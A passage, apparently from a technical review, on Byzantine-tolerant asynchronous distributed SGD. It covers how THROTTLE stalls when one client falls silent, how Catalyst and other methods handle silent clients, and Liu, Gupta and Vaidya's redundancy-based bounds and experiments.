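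THROTTLE also improved training when no client was Byzantine. On a least-squares problem with 40 clients and 32,000 gradients, ordinary asynchronous SGD ended with an average remaining error of 0.00014. THROTTLE reached 0.000007 with φ = 1.1 and 0.000003 with φ = 1.5, partly because it allowed step sizes at least three times as large. The text describes 1.1 as the better factor, although the average error was lower with 1.5. The methods were compared by number of gradients, not elapsed time.

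### One client that never reports

THROTTLE waits for all n clients before it ends a round, although a protocol that must tolerate f silent nodes can wait for at most n − f. If one client crashes, the round never ends. The other clients keep computing, but the weights on their updates keep shrinking. With ten clients and φ = 3, the updates from the remaining nine have a total weight of at most 5.4 for the rest of the run. If gradients have length at most 1 and the step size is 0.1, the model can move at most 0.54 further. After ten updates from each remaining client, all future updates together weigh about 0.0002, so training has effectively stopped.

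A Byzantine client can cause this by doing nothing. The theorem still holds, but the effective number of steps stops growing, so the terms that should vanish don't. Otsuka and colleagues give no time-out or other rule for this case. They tested a client that paused for 100 times its computing time after every gradient, but it still supplied 1.7 percent of all gradients, compared with an average of 2.5 percent. Ending each round once n − f clients have reported would let training continue, but the theorem doesn't cover that version, and Byzantine clients could make up a larger share of those n − f than of all n.

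Catalyst, an algorithm by Cox and colleagues, doesn't wait for every client. Its server accepts one update per client for each version of the model, so no client can flood it with updates. Once it has 2f + 1 updates for the latest version, it groups them by direction, averages the largest group and moves on to the next version. It still uses late updates for the last few versions, but gives older ones less weight. Cox and colleagues state that 2f + 1 clients are enough. But if f of those stay silent, the server never receives the 2f + 1 updates it needs, so tolerating silent clients requires n ≥ 3f + 1.

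| Method | What happens if one client falls silent for good |
|---|---|
| Kardam | Training continues if at least 2f + 1 clients keep reporting |
| BASGD | After a time-out, other clients fill the silent client's buffer |
| Dahan and Levy | The server keeps the client's last vector, whose share of the weight shrinks |
| Catalyst | Training continues if at least 2f + 1 clients keep reporting |
| THROTTLE | The round never ends and the updates shrink towards zero |

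### When late clients are redundant

Ignoring a silent client is harmless if the others' data lead to the same model. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) define a measure of this redundancy in *Utilizing Redundancy in Cost Functions for Resilience in Distributed Optimization and Learning*. When no clients are Byzantine, their losses are redundant to degree ε if leaving out any k of them moves the minimizer of their sum by at most ε. Every problem has some such ε, and a smaller ε means more redundancy.

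In each step, their server waits for gradients of the current model from n − k clients, adds them up and updates the model. It never has to find out whether the other k are slow or silent, and a client can't gain influence by sending more. If L is the largest curvature of the losses and μ the smallest curvature of their averages, the final distance from the true minimum is at most

$$\frac{2kL}{\alpha\mu}\,\varepsilon \qquad\text{with}\qquad \alpha = 1-\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{L}{\mu}$$

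Suppose ten clients have losses ½(θ − x)², where each client has its own x between 0 and 1, and k = 1. The minimum is at the mean of the ten values, and leaving one out moves it by at most 0.1. Since L = μ = 1, α is 0.9 and the bound is 0.22. The actual error is at most 0.1, even if the same client is late every time.

The theorem requires α to be positive. If L is ten times μ, the server can't ignore even one client in ten. The theorem also requires strongly convex losses. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, although Liu and colleagues argue that many are near a minimum. A variant of the algorithm also accepts gradients from the last few versions of the model. It has the same error bound but may take longer to converge.

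With Byzantine clients, the server combines the n − k gradients using a robust rule, and the error is again proportional to ε. Liu and colleagues also cite their earlier proof that no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε against Byzantine clients unless the losses have a matching degree of redundancy.

They tested this with 20 clients, three of them Byzantine, on pictures of digits and clothing. Each client had only two of the ten classes, and four clients shared each class. Ignoring up to ten clients per step barely changed the accuracy after a given number of steps, but it reduced communication time. Most of that saving came from ignoring the first few clients.

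However, the late clients were chosen at random at each step, so each class still contributed over time. Accuracy can fall sharply if the same clients are always late and hold data that no other client has, as Del Pozzo and colleagues' simulation showed.
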